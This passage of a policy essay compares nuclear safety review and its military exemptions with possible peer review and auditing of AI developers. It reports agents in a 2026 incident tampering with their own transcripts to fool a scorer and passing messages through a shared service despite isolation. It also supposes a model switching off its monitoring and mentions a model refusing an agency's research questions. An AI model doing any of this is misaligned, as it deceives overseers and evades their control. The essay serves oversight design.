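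The early accidents don't fit this explanation well. The CNS would not have covered the Windscale reactor that caught fire in 1957, which made plutonium for British bombs, or the tank that exploded near Kyshtym that year, which belonged to a Soviet weapons plant.

India objected to the exemption when it signed the convention. In a declaration printed in the IAEA's list of declarations and reservations, it said that such a treaty "should cover all nuclear power plants, civil and military". But India did not offer to report on military reactors of its own, and it ratified the treaty in 2005 with the exemption still in place.

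Ukraine made a different kind of exemption. It declared that the convention would not apply to the "Shelter", the structure over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor, because no technology existed to make it safe. Austria protested that this put the convention's whole purpose at risk. Still, Ukraine had named the building and given its reason, so other governments could tell that the review did not cover it.

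A sister treaty, the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (Centre for International Law, 1997), set up a similar review for used fuel and radioactive waste. It covers military waste only if the state declares it or hands it over permanently to a purely civilian programme. Under the preamble, states should manage exempt waste according to the treaty's objectives, but they do not have to report on it. Even when the treaty covers military waste, the state has "exclusive discretion" over whether to share classified information about it.

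The United States normally transfers all its military waste to civilian programmes for disposal, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2003). Other governments can therefore review how it disposes of the waste, though not the weapons work that produced it. The administration also promised the committee that the US national report would contain only information already public.

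### Exemptions from safeguards

Nuclear safeguards have military exemptions too. The broadest lets nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities they offer for inspection. According to the preamble to Britain's agreement with the IAEA (UK government, 2018), all parties to the NPT have promised "to co-operate in facilitating" safeguards, and states without nuclear weapons have promised "to accept" them.

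States without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption, set out in paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements (available from the Federation of American Scientists). A state that withdraws material from safeguards for submarine fuel must make clear to the agency that this breaks no promise to use the material peacefully, and that it will not use the material to make explosives.

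The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. The agency learns how much material is outside safeguards and what it consists of. But its consent must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

No country has yet completed such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are each discussing one for nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay at sea for long periods where inspectors cannot reach the fuel. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna promised that the IAEA would still be able to confirm that the country had not diverted any declared material. Australia and the IAEA were still working out how.

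China wants the IAEA's Board and all its members to decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, while the United States says the agency already has authority to negotiate this, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. So an exemption that governments wrote more than 50 years ago still hasn't had a practical test.

A supplier can insist on checks even where the rules allow secrecy, which gives South Korea another reason to cooperate with the IAEA. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not trust the country with nuclear material if its talks with the agency went badly.

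### Why the line could be drawn for reactors

Governments could exempt military reactors without exempting civil ones because the two are mostly separate. A submarine carries its reactor on board, and a naval crew runs it. US submarine reactors also run on uranium enriched to over 90%, which no commercial power station uses. A power station has its own site and staff, so reviewers can spend weeks there without learning how a submarine works.

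Military reactors can also have their own safety reviewers. Australia set up a separate regulator for naval nuclear safety in 2025, before it had any nuclear-powered submarines.

But civilian and military nuclear work are not completely separate. Since 2003 the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee has made tritium, a form of hydrogen, for American nuclear weapons while also supplying electricity. The NRC licenses the plant, and the State Department told the president that the CNS would cover every commercial reactor with an NRC licence. Reviewers can examine how the crew runs the reactor without examining how weapons designers use the tritium.

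An AI developer with military customers is more like Watts Bar than a submarine, because it does much of the same work for its military and civilian customers.

### Developers' defence work

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic also had ClaudeGov, a version of its Claude model for national security customers. In February 2026 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Outsiders know much less about how far the companies use the same staff and computers for military and civil work.

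The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides some evidence about whether the two can be separated. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, but Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits in its contract. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

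The courts split over the two designations. In August a California judge found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*), but the Pentagon could meanwhile keep excluding the company under the second law.

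The appeals court's reasoning matters for a safety review. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov once it was deployed, but the majority still concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

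The judges asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and they resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour, so their ruling is not a scientific finding about Claude. But the basic point is sound, because a model keeps the habits it learned in training when its developer copies it onto a classified network. That applies to cheating on tests as much as to refusing orders.

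Less is publicly known about Chinese developers. The Chinese government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. That June an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

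These accusations come from a rival government and do not show how much military work either company does. But each government can now describe the other's leading developers as military suppliers, so a review that exempted military suppliers might cover almost none of the leading developers.

### Exempting sites or uses

An AI review could protect military secrets in at least three ways. It could exempt classified sites, exempt military uses, or cover the shared development process but not military applications.

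An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer spends 95% of a model's training computing power on a version that all customers share, 4% on finishing the civil product, and 1% on a military version trained in a classified data centre.

| What the review leaves out | Share of training that reviewers could examine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Classified sites** | 99% | The developer can move risky work into a classified site |
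| **All training that serves a military use** | 4% | The shared version drops out of the review |
| **Military versions and what the military does with them** | 99%, wherever the shared training takes place | Shared records may contain military secrets |

These percentages measure computing power, not danger. The last 1% of training might remove the model's refusals or teach it to control weapons.

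Exempting classified sites would be the simplest option and the closest to nuclear practice. Everyone would know which sites were closed to reviewers, and nobody would have to argue about what a particular model was for. But a developer could avoid review by starting its next training run in a classified data centre, which a utility can't do by moving a power station into a naval base. A government with a risky project would have good reason to ask the developer to do this.

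An exemption for military uses would follow paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, but the rule is harder to apply to software. Copies of one model can serve a bank and an air force at the same time, whereas uranium in a submarine cannot also be in a power station. Military uses are also hard to distinguish from civilian ones, since a model that finds flaws in software could help a hospital repair its computers or an army attack a power grid.

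One part of paragraph 14 would still be worth copying. The IAEA needs to know how much nuclear material has left safeguards, but not what a submarine does. An AI developer could similarly declare that it has made a military version of a model, which shared model that version came from, and which government office is responsible for its safety. This would reveal few secrets and would stop people from assuming that a good review of the public model also covered the military one.

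### Reviewing the shared work

Reviewing the shared work would lose the least safety information. Reviewers would look at how the developer trains, tests and monitors the models that all its customers rely on, but would not ask about targets, classified data or soldiers' instructions to a model. The problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose in OpenAI's own training and testing, so such a review could have found them without examining any military work.

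This approach creates a security risk. If training determines when a model refuses an order, an enemy who understood the training might learn how to make the model refuse. The American government has argued in court that Anthropic's training could disrupt government operations, so it is unlikely to let Chinese reviewers study that training freely. Reviewers might have to come from countries that both sides accept, or limit themselves to examining how the developer makes decisions.

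Accidents in military use would also stay hidden, so other developers could not learn from them. A national reviewer with a security clearance could investigate these accidents, much as Australia's naval regulator oversees submarine reactors. This might make the military version safer, but a rival government would have only the reviewer's assurance of that.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members protect secrets without exempting military sites from inspection. A member that suspects a breach can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, military or civil. The host then uses "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

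The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present, or let the inspectors see only a few rooms, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns in another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also provides for managed access.

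Managed access is a weaker precedent than it looks, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Several governments rehearsed the procedure, but a rehearsal can't show what a host would do if it had something to hide.

Chemical inspectors also have a simpler question to answer. They can use an instrument that shows whether a nerve agent is present without revealing what else is in the sample. An AI reviewer who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning has to read what the managers wrote, and the same document may name a military customer.

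A developer could still adapt some of these methods. It could black out customers' names and let reviewers read sensitive records on its premises without taking copies, as IAEA inspectors do with some design drawings. Reviewers could also choose records at random, so that the developer couldn't show them only its best work.

Suppose a developer has records of 200 safety alerts, and its staff mishandled 10 of them. If reviewers choose 30 records at random, they have about an 81% chance of seeing at least one mishandled alert. But if the developer may withhold 20 records as military and includes all 10 mishandled alerts among them, the reviewers won't see any mishandled alerts, even if they read all 180 remaining records.

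The developer should therefore have to state how many records it has withheld, and someone with a security clearance should check that each one concerns military work. If that person works for the developer's government, a foreign rival may suspect that the developer and the government are hiding the same thing. A checker from a third country would be more convincing, but the government would have to agree to give a foreigner clearance.

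## What would a review of an AI developer's safety management examine?

A review of an AI developer's safety management would examine who can stop dangerous work, what information reaches those people, and whether staff do what the company's safety framework promises. Reviewers could learn most of this from documents, interviews and demonstrations. They would not need to see a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

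Outsiders already test AI models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, they paid comparatively little attention to how developers govern risk. The visit described here is therefore imaginary, but it draws on published proposals and on what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### A two-week visit

Suppose a developer invites a team of 12 reviewers, most of whom work on safety, security or engineering at other developers. The visit follows the steps of an OSART mission, and each reviewer takes one subject. The visit lasts ten working days, so the team has 120 person-days.

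OSART teams compare a plant with the IAEA's standards. Brundage and colleagues found no standards for frontier AI that were both detailed and widely accepted, so a team reviewing an AI developer would have to start from the developer's own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this a compliance review. It checks whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, but not whether those promises are good enough. Reviewers from other developers could also advise on the promises themselves.

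| Subject | Main evidence | What the host might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to stop a training run** | Organisation charts, records of decisions, interviews, a practice emergency | Release dates, legal advice |
| **Path of test results** | The documents behind one decision, from the first test report to the final approval | Test questions about weapons, exact scores |
| **Incidents** | The incident log, alerts, messages between on-call staff | Victims' names, security flaws still open |
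| **Staff concerns** | Private interviews, an anonymous survey, records of past complaints | Names, personnel files |
| **Containment of agents** | Lists of permissions and shared services, a demonstration | Detailed plans of security systems |
| **Security** | Lists of who has access, outside security reports, overdue repairs | Passwords, security flaws still open |
| **The safety framework** | The records that staff kept for each promise | Details of training methods |

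### Stopping a training run

The reviewers might begin by asking who can stop a training run, putting the question separately to the chief executive, the head of safety and the engineer on duty. If the answers differ, the reviewers have found a weakness. The developer's safety framework may not make this clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 such frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. It also found that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

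Even a clear rule may not work in practice, so the reviewers would ask when somebody last stopped a run and how managers reacted. If nobody ever has, the team could simulate an emergency in which the engineer on duty gets an alert at two o'clock on a Sunday morning that an agent has reached the internet. She would have to show whom she would call and what she could do if nobody answered. The exercise might reveal a problem that an organisation chart wouldn't show, such as her account not having permission to stop the run.

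The person with the power to stop a run also needs to hear about problems. Reviewers could check this with what Homewood and colleagues call a walkthrough, following one piece of work from beginning to end and noting who is responsible for each step. They might take the latest release and read the testers' original report, the summary their manager wrote, and the slides for the executive who approved the release. Suppose the testers wrote that the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 200 runs, but the slides read "no significant concerns". A reviewer wouldn't need to know how the model works to see that the warning was left out. The host could black out the test questions, but reviewers would need to see the testers' conclusions to make this comparison.

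Reviewers can also check specific promises. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that unresolved issues would automatically pause the work, according to CyberScoop. Reviewers could compare the time of each problem with the time of its alert. If 54 of 60 alerts had arrived within 30 minutes and the six late ones had all come at weekends, they could recommend improving the weekend alerts. They would also ask who could override an automatic pause and how often anyone had done so.

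### Incident logs and staff concerns

A host's incident log contains only what staff chose to record. Reviewers should therefore begin with other records, such as alerts, repair requests and messages between on-call staff, and check whether the serious cases reached the log. They should also read related cases together. OpenAI's staff dealt with several separate warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and a reviewer who read them together might have asked what connected them.

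AI developers have an extra problem, because agents may tamper with the records of their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, covers about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had made the transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents seemed to want to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. A reviewer should ask where a developer keeps its logs and whether its agents can change them.

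Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the records, if people feel free to talk. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or have signed confidentiality agreements. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be criticising. A company's lawyers also worry, because evidence that managers knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court.

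The team could choose staff at random, interview them without their managers present, and ask the host to confirm in writing that its confidentiality agreements allow this. It could then find out what happened to the last ten concerns that staff raised. The host could remove names, as long as reviewers could still see how serious each concern was and how long managers took to answer it.

### Containment and security

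The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated by leaving messages in Artifactory, a service from which they installed software. METR understands that Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep users apart. A reviewer who asked for a list of every service the agents shared could have noticed this gap without running a model, although OpenAI's engineers had the same information and missed the danger.

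The team could also ask to see a harmless program try to reach the internet and contact a copy of itself. If the program fails, the developer has closed the routes it tried. A more capable model might still find another route, so the reviewers should ask how quickly staff would notice if one did.

On security, reviewers would ask who can copy the model weights, how soon departing employees lose their access, and how many known flaws are overdue for repair. They could rely on outside certificates for some of this. Anthropic, for example, already has one for ISO 27001, an information security standard. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well and its research systems badly. They say that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

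Reviewers are also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a mistake in a customer's settings during a compliance review and later used it to access sensitive data at the bank Capital One. A developer hosting a review could reasonably exclude passwords, model weights and unfixed security flaws. It could show other sensitive documents only on its own premises and record which files each reviewer opens.

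### Checking the safety framework

Some promises in safety frameworks are too vague for anyone to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating them into specific controls. Their example is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. A company might promise to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. Reviewers could then check whether the company had made two people responsible for monitoring the safety case, reviewed possible threats every quarter, and held a staff meeting about the safety case after each release.

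If reviewers still can't tell whether the company has kept a promise, they should say so in their report. The company would then know which parts of its framework to rewrite.

Stelling and colleagues had already scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

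The difference was greatest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, and the combined best practices would have earned 75%. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the companies scored zero for internal audit. The difference is encouraging for peer review, because a developer's competitors may already do much of what it needs to learn.

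These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. A developer may have careful engineers and a poor document, or the reverse. Reviewers could find out which by visiting the developer, but not by rereading its framework.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence people should have in an audit. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

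| Level | Length | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | Months | Deeper access to important systems, decision records, interviews across the company | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
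| **AAL-3** | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous | Checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-year if companies agreed on methods and on ways to protect secrets. The two highest levels were not yet feasible.

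The imaginary visit would give no more assurance than AAL-1. It would cover more of the company than an AAL-1 audit, which focuses on one system, but the reviewers would do little testing and would have to trust much of what the host told them. The limited assurance matters less if the host only wants advice.

Questions about who can stop a run or read the logs apply to every model a company has, so the visit would also avoid what the paper calls portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine the company's best-known product and miss a riskier system. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in is an example of such a system.

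Both papers propose something closer to a financial audit than to an INPO review. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Homewood and colleagues consider accountants, consultants, law firms and specialists in AI testing, and suggest combining a large accounting firm with AI experts. Neither proposal relies on borrowing staff from competitors, which is how INPO finds many of its reviewers.

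An independent auditor will seem more trustworthy to the public than an engineer from another developer, but may know less about the work. For example, an accountant could confirm that a committee met before a release, while an engineer might also ask why the committee received the test results only an hour before it met.

AI companies have tried something like peer review at least once, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. But neither reviewed how the other company was run.

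### The METR and Redwood investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that visitors can learn a lot in a short time but depend heavily on the host. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and studied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI did not pay METR but provided about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

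The return visits led to a substantially different report. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, and they revised their report.

The investigators still could not read everything because many transcripts were enormous, so they used AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators caught the agents making mistakes and could not be sure they would have noticed any deception. A management review would have less of this problem, since people can read the minutes of a meeting themselves.

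The investigation did not cover how OpenAI managed safety. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its plans for repairs. The agreed period began on 26 June, but the investigators worked almost entirely on events from 7 July. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also look for the causes in a model's training and ask whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

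OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to METR's conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators again affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. Any reviewer who needs another invitation will feel the same pressure.

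OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, separately validated the main findings of OpenAI's own inquiry. This is useful support for the company's account, but OpenAI chose and engaged the advisers.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a developer would not have to wait for an incident. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to accept such "embedded" evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch managers make a decision, whereas a visiting team has to reconstruct it from records. But someone who spends years in one office may become too friendly with the people there. Their usefulness would depend largely on who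 can remove them, which meetings they can attend, and whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The promise of embedded evaluators is voluntary, and so is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It could bring auditors into most of the leading American developers, but a company would not break any law by ignoring it.

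California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

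New York and Illinois have followed California with similar measures. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

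Laws like these make a peer review easier because they give reviewers a written framework to check. But fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise very little. Reviewers who helped a developer write a clearer, stricter framework would expose the developer to more fines.

### INPO's conditions and AI developers

American nuclear utilities support INPO because they fear that one company's accident could hurt them all. This fear applies only partly to AI developers, because a smaller failure at one developer might send its customers to a competitor. The utilities also share the cost of a large accident through an insurance pool. A similar arrangement among AI developers would give them a stronger reason to care about one another's mistakes.

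Insurance could help in other ways. Brundage and colleagues mention a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company that could let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, much as nuclear plants with good INPO scores get lower premiums. Insurance would help most if developers themselves needed it and had difficulty getting it without a good review.

The small number of frontier developers makes peer review easier. INPO has 22 members, and Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies with published safety frameworks. The chief executives of those 12 companies could hold a yearly meeting like INPO's.

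Competition is a much bigger obstacle to peer review among AI developers than among nuclear utilities. A training method that stops a model from cheating may also make the model a better product, so the developer that invented the method will want to keep it secret. Reviewers from rival companies might also learn when the developer plans to release its next model.

Developers could borrow a method from company mergers, in which a "clean team" sees the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. A reviewer on loan from another developer might agree not to work on competing products for some time after the review. Few companies would want to lend their best engineers on those terms. Retired staff and specialists from non-profit groups could fill some of the places, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

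Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree to. Advice to one company about its weekend alerts should cause little trouble. But if several developers used the reviews to agree to delay their next models, a competition authority might treat this as collusion, even if they did it for safety. They would need clear legal permission first.

AI companies also change faster than nuclear plants, so INPO's four-year cycle would be far too slow. A developer might replace its models several times between visits. Management changes more slowly than models, and Brundage and colleagues suggest examining it once or twice a year. They also suggest extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the fastest-changing parts.

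Staff are less likely to speak frankly when their company could be fined for what they admit. Homewood and colleagues note that keeping a review completely secret can make staff more open, but gives outsiders no assurance. INPO's compromise would also suit AI. Its reports stay private, but the regulator learns of any breach that companies must report by law.

INPO also benefits from a regulator that can close a plant. California's maximum fine for one violation is only two and a half times the value of the computing credits that METR's team used in six days, and a developer in a hurry might decide to pay it. Peer review of American AI developers would be much stronger if a government could order a developer that had ignored serious advice to stop a training run.

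AI developers easily meet the condition about numbers but only partly meet the one about shared fate. Competition is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Developers could probably exchange lessons about alerts, incident logs and containment now, since these reveal little about how to build a better model. Reviews of training methods would need either independent experts or much more trust.

### Good management and safe models

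A well-managed developer can still release a dangerous model. An invented example shows why. Suppose that one new model in five has a serious hidden fault. A well-run developer finds and fixes 70% of these faults before release, and a badly run one fixes 30%. The share of released models that still have a hidden fault is:

Well-run developer: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

Badly run developer: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14%

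Good management more than halves the danger in this example, so a review that helped a developer move from the second group to the first would be well worth two weeks. But six in every 100 of the well-run developer's models would still be faulty, and reviewers could not tell which six from the minutes or incident logs.

Testing the models would help, but it can't prove that they are safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, as saying that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Nobody can think of every situation in which a model might cause harm, and small changes in the wording of a test can change the result.

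Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require audits of models, security and governance together. Model tests might catch a fault that a careful company had missed, and a governance audit might find that nobody had acted on a fault the testers reported.

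## Can review by invitation reassure a rival?

An invited review can reassure a rival only as far as the rival believes the reviewers would have found any serious problem. This is hard to believe because the host decides when the reviewers come, where they go and what they cover, and can often keep their report private. A host that fears the result can choose not to invite them. The host's staff also have reason to say less if a hostile government could read their answers.

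### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign developer has a serious problem, such as nobody being able to stop a dangerous training run in time. Outside experts then visit the developer and report no serious problem.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the experts never raise a false alarm, so a sound developer always gets a clean report. A deficient developer gets one only if they miss the deficiency. If they had a 20% chance of catching it, the government should now put the danger at:

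(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 26%

| Chance that reviewers would catch a serious deficiency | Chance of a deficiency after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

A clean report from a weak review leaves the government almost as worried as before. The government also has to estimate for itself how likely the review was to catch a problem. An ally might assume 60% and feel much safer, while a suspicious rival assumes that the host hid its weaknesses and learns almost nothing from the same report.

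### What raises the catch rate

Reviewers have to look in the right place, find honest evidence there and recognise what it means. Suppose their chances of managing these steps are 50%, 80% and 50%, each assuming that they managed the one before:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.20, or 20%

Better experts might recognise the problem 90% of the time, but this alone would raise the catch rate only to 36%. Chances of 80%, 90% and 85% at the three steps would raise it to about 61%. To catch 90% of problems, the reviewers would need to succeed about 97% of the time at each step, which would be hard for a team that relies on its host's cooperation.

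The host has the most control over where the reviewers look. It can improve their chances of finding problems by letting them choose records at random, visit at short notice and ask about models it uses only internally. Reviewers can trust the evidence only if staff can speak without fear and the host cannot easily edit the records.

Some useful records may come from outside the company. The Lowy Institute commentary cites early research suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Reviewers could compare electricity records with the developer's list of training runs and ask about any run missing from it, though the records would not show whether a model was misaligned.

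A rival will also have more faith that a review would catch problems if it trusts somebody on the team. American and Russian experts have served together on a nuclear mission to China, and an AI review team could also include experts from rival countries. A Chinese engineer who joined a visit to an American developer could promise to keep the developer's secrets and still tell Beijing whether the team went everywhere it asked to go.

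Repeated visits can also help. If each of five visits had an independent 20% chance of catching the deficiency, the chance of all five missing it would be 0.80⁵, or about 33%. Five clean reports would reduce the government's estimate from 30% to about 12%.

In practice the visits are unlikely to be independent, because a host can hide the same thing every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that any deficiency lies in a data centre closed to visitors. Even if the reviewers caught everything elsewhere, the estimate could not fall below:

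(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 18%

Later visits reveal more if the team has new members and reviews different subjects. They can also show whether the host acted on earlier advice, as the 2020 follow-up mission to Japan's nuclear regulator did.

Reviewers could build a track record over the years by publishing, whenever a serious incident comes to light, whether they had visited that developer and whether they had noticed the weakness behind the incident. A rival would then have some basis for estimating how often reviewers notice such weaknesses.

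### Candour and disclosure

Outsiders can't learn much from a review that stays private, but staff may hide more from reviewers who publish everything. Suppose that private reviewers would catch a serious deficiency 60% of the time, and that reviewers who publish their findings would catch it only 20% of the time. If the developer fixes whatever they find, the chance that it is still deficient afterwards is:

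Private review: 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.12, or 12%

Published review: 0.30 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.24, or 24%

In this example, the private review makes the rival safer than the published one does, even though the rival never reads the private report. But publication also puts pressure on a developer to fix its problems. If the developer fixed everything in the published report but less than a third of what private reviewers found, the published review would leave less danger.

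A rival cannot easily tell which of these cases it is in. Private review may make the developer safer, but the rival has to take the result on trust. Washington thought collegial review could lead states to follow nuclear safety standards when combined with peer pressure and public scrutiny. The public can scrutinise a review only if someone publishes at least part of the result.

One compromise is for reviewers to give the developer frank advice in private and publish a short statement about the visit. The statement could list what the reviewers asked to see, what the developer refused to show them, and how many serious recommendations it had not carried out a year later. A rival who read that two remained would have reason to worry, but would not learn how to break into the developer's computers.

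Aviation rules protect candour in another way. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The annex also restricts the release of some evidence, such as cockpit voice recordings. An AI agreement could similarly stop governments from fining a developer over what its staff told reviewers, except for breaches on an agreed list.

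This protection is much weaker between rivals. A government can promise not to fine a foreign company, but its intelligence service could still use any security flaw the reviewers saw. Reviewers from a rival country would therefore have to avoid seeing some details, so they would catch fewer problems.

### When refusal becomes telling

A developer that refuses a review today reveals very little, because most developers have never had one. A refusal would reveal more if reviews became normal. Suppose again that a rival sees a 30% chance that a developer is deficient, and that half of deficient developers refuse a review. How much a refusal should change the rival's estimate depends on what share of sound developers also refuse.

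| Sound developers that accept | Chance that a developer that refuses is deficient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% |

The first few developers to accept a review therefore give up more privacy for less credit, although they make it more embarrassing for others to refuse later. Large customers and insurers could speed up acceptance by asking every developer for a recent review.

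A rival can't easily tell why a developer has refused a review. A sound developer might refuse because it has a military contract or fears for its trade secrets, and a deficient one can give the same reasons. A refusal would be more informative if developers could exclude military work or trade secrets from the visit and still admit the review team.

### Reviews that governments cannot easily refuse

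After Fukushima, the European Union made one kind of nuclear peer review compulsory. Under Directive 2014/87/Euratom, member states choose a safety topic together at least every six years. Each government assesses its own installations, publishes the assessment and invites the other members to review it, with the European Commission observing. The government must then act on the findings.

The first review, in 2017 and 2018, dealt with ageing reactors. Sixteen member states took part, along with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Their experts read one another's reports, sent written questions and met for a workshop. They found no major deficiencies in how countries managed ageing at power stations, but many countries lacked a systematic programme for research reactors. A second review, on fire protection, began in 2023.

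Under this method, no individual host chooses the subject or date of the review. Governments are also spared the embarrassment of being singled out, since all are reviewed together. The evidence still starts with each government's report on itself. The Commission can take a member to the EU's Court of Justice for not carrying out the directive, but the United States and China share no such court.

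The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began with voluntary reviews in 1996 and has required its members to undergo audits since 1999. Its auditors, many of them from national aviation authorities, check whether a government has the laws, inspectors and licensing procedures to oversee its airlines. At first, other governments saw only summaries. In 2004 ICAO's members agreed to share the full reports with one another, and the agency now publishes a score for each country.

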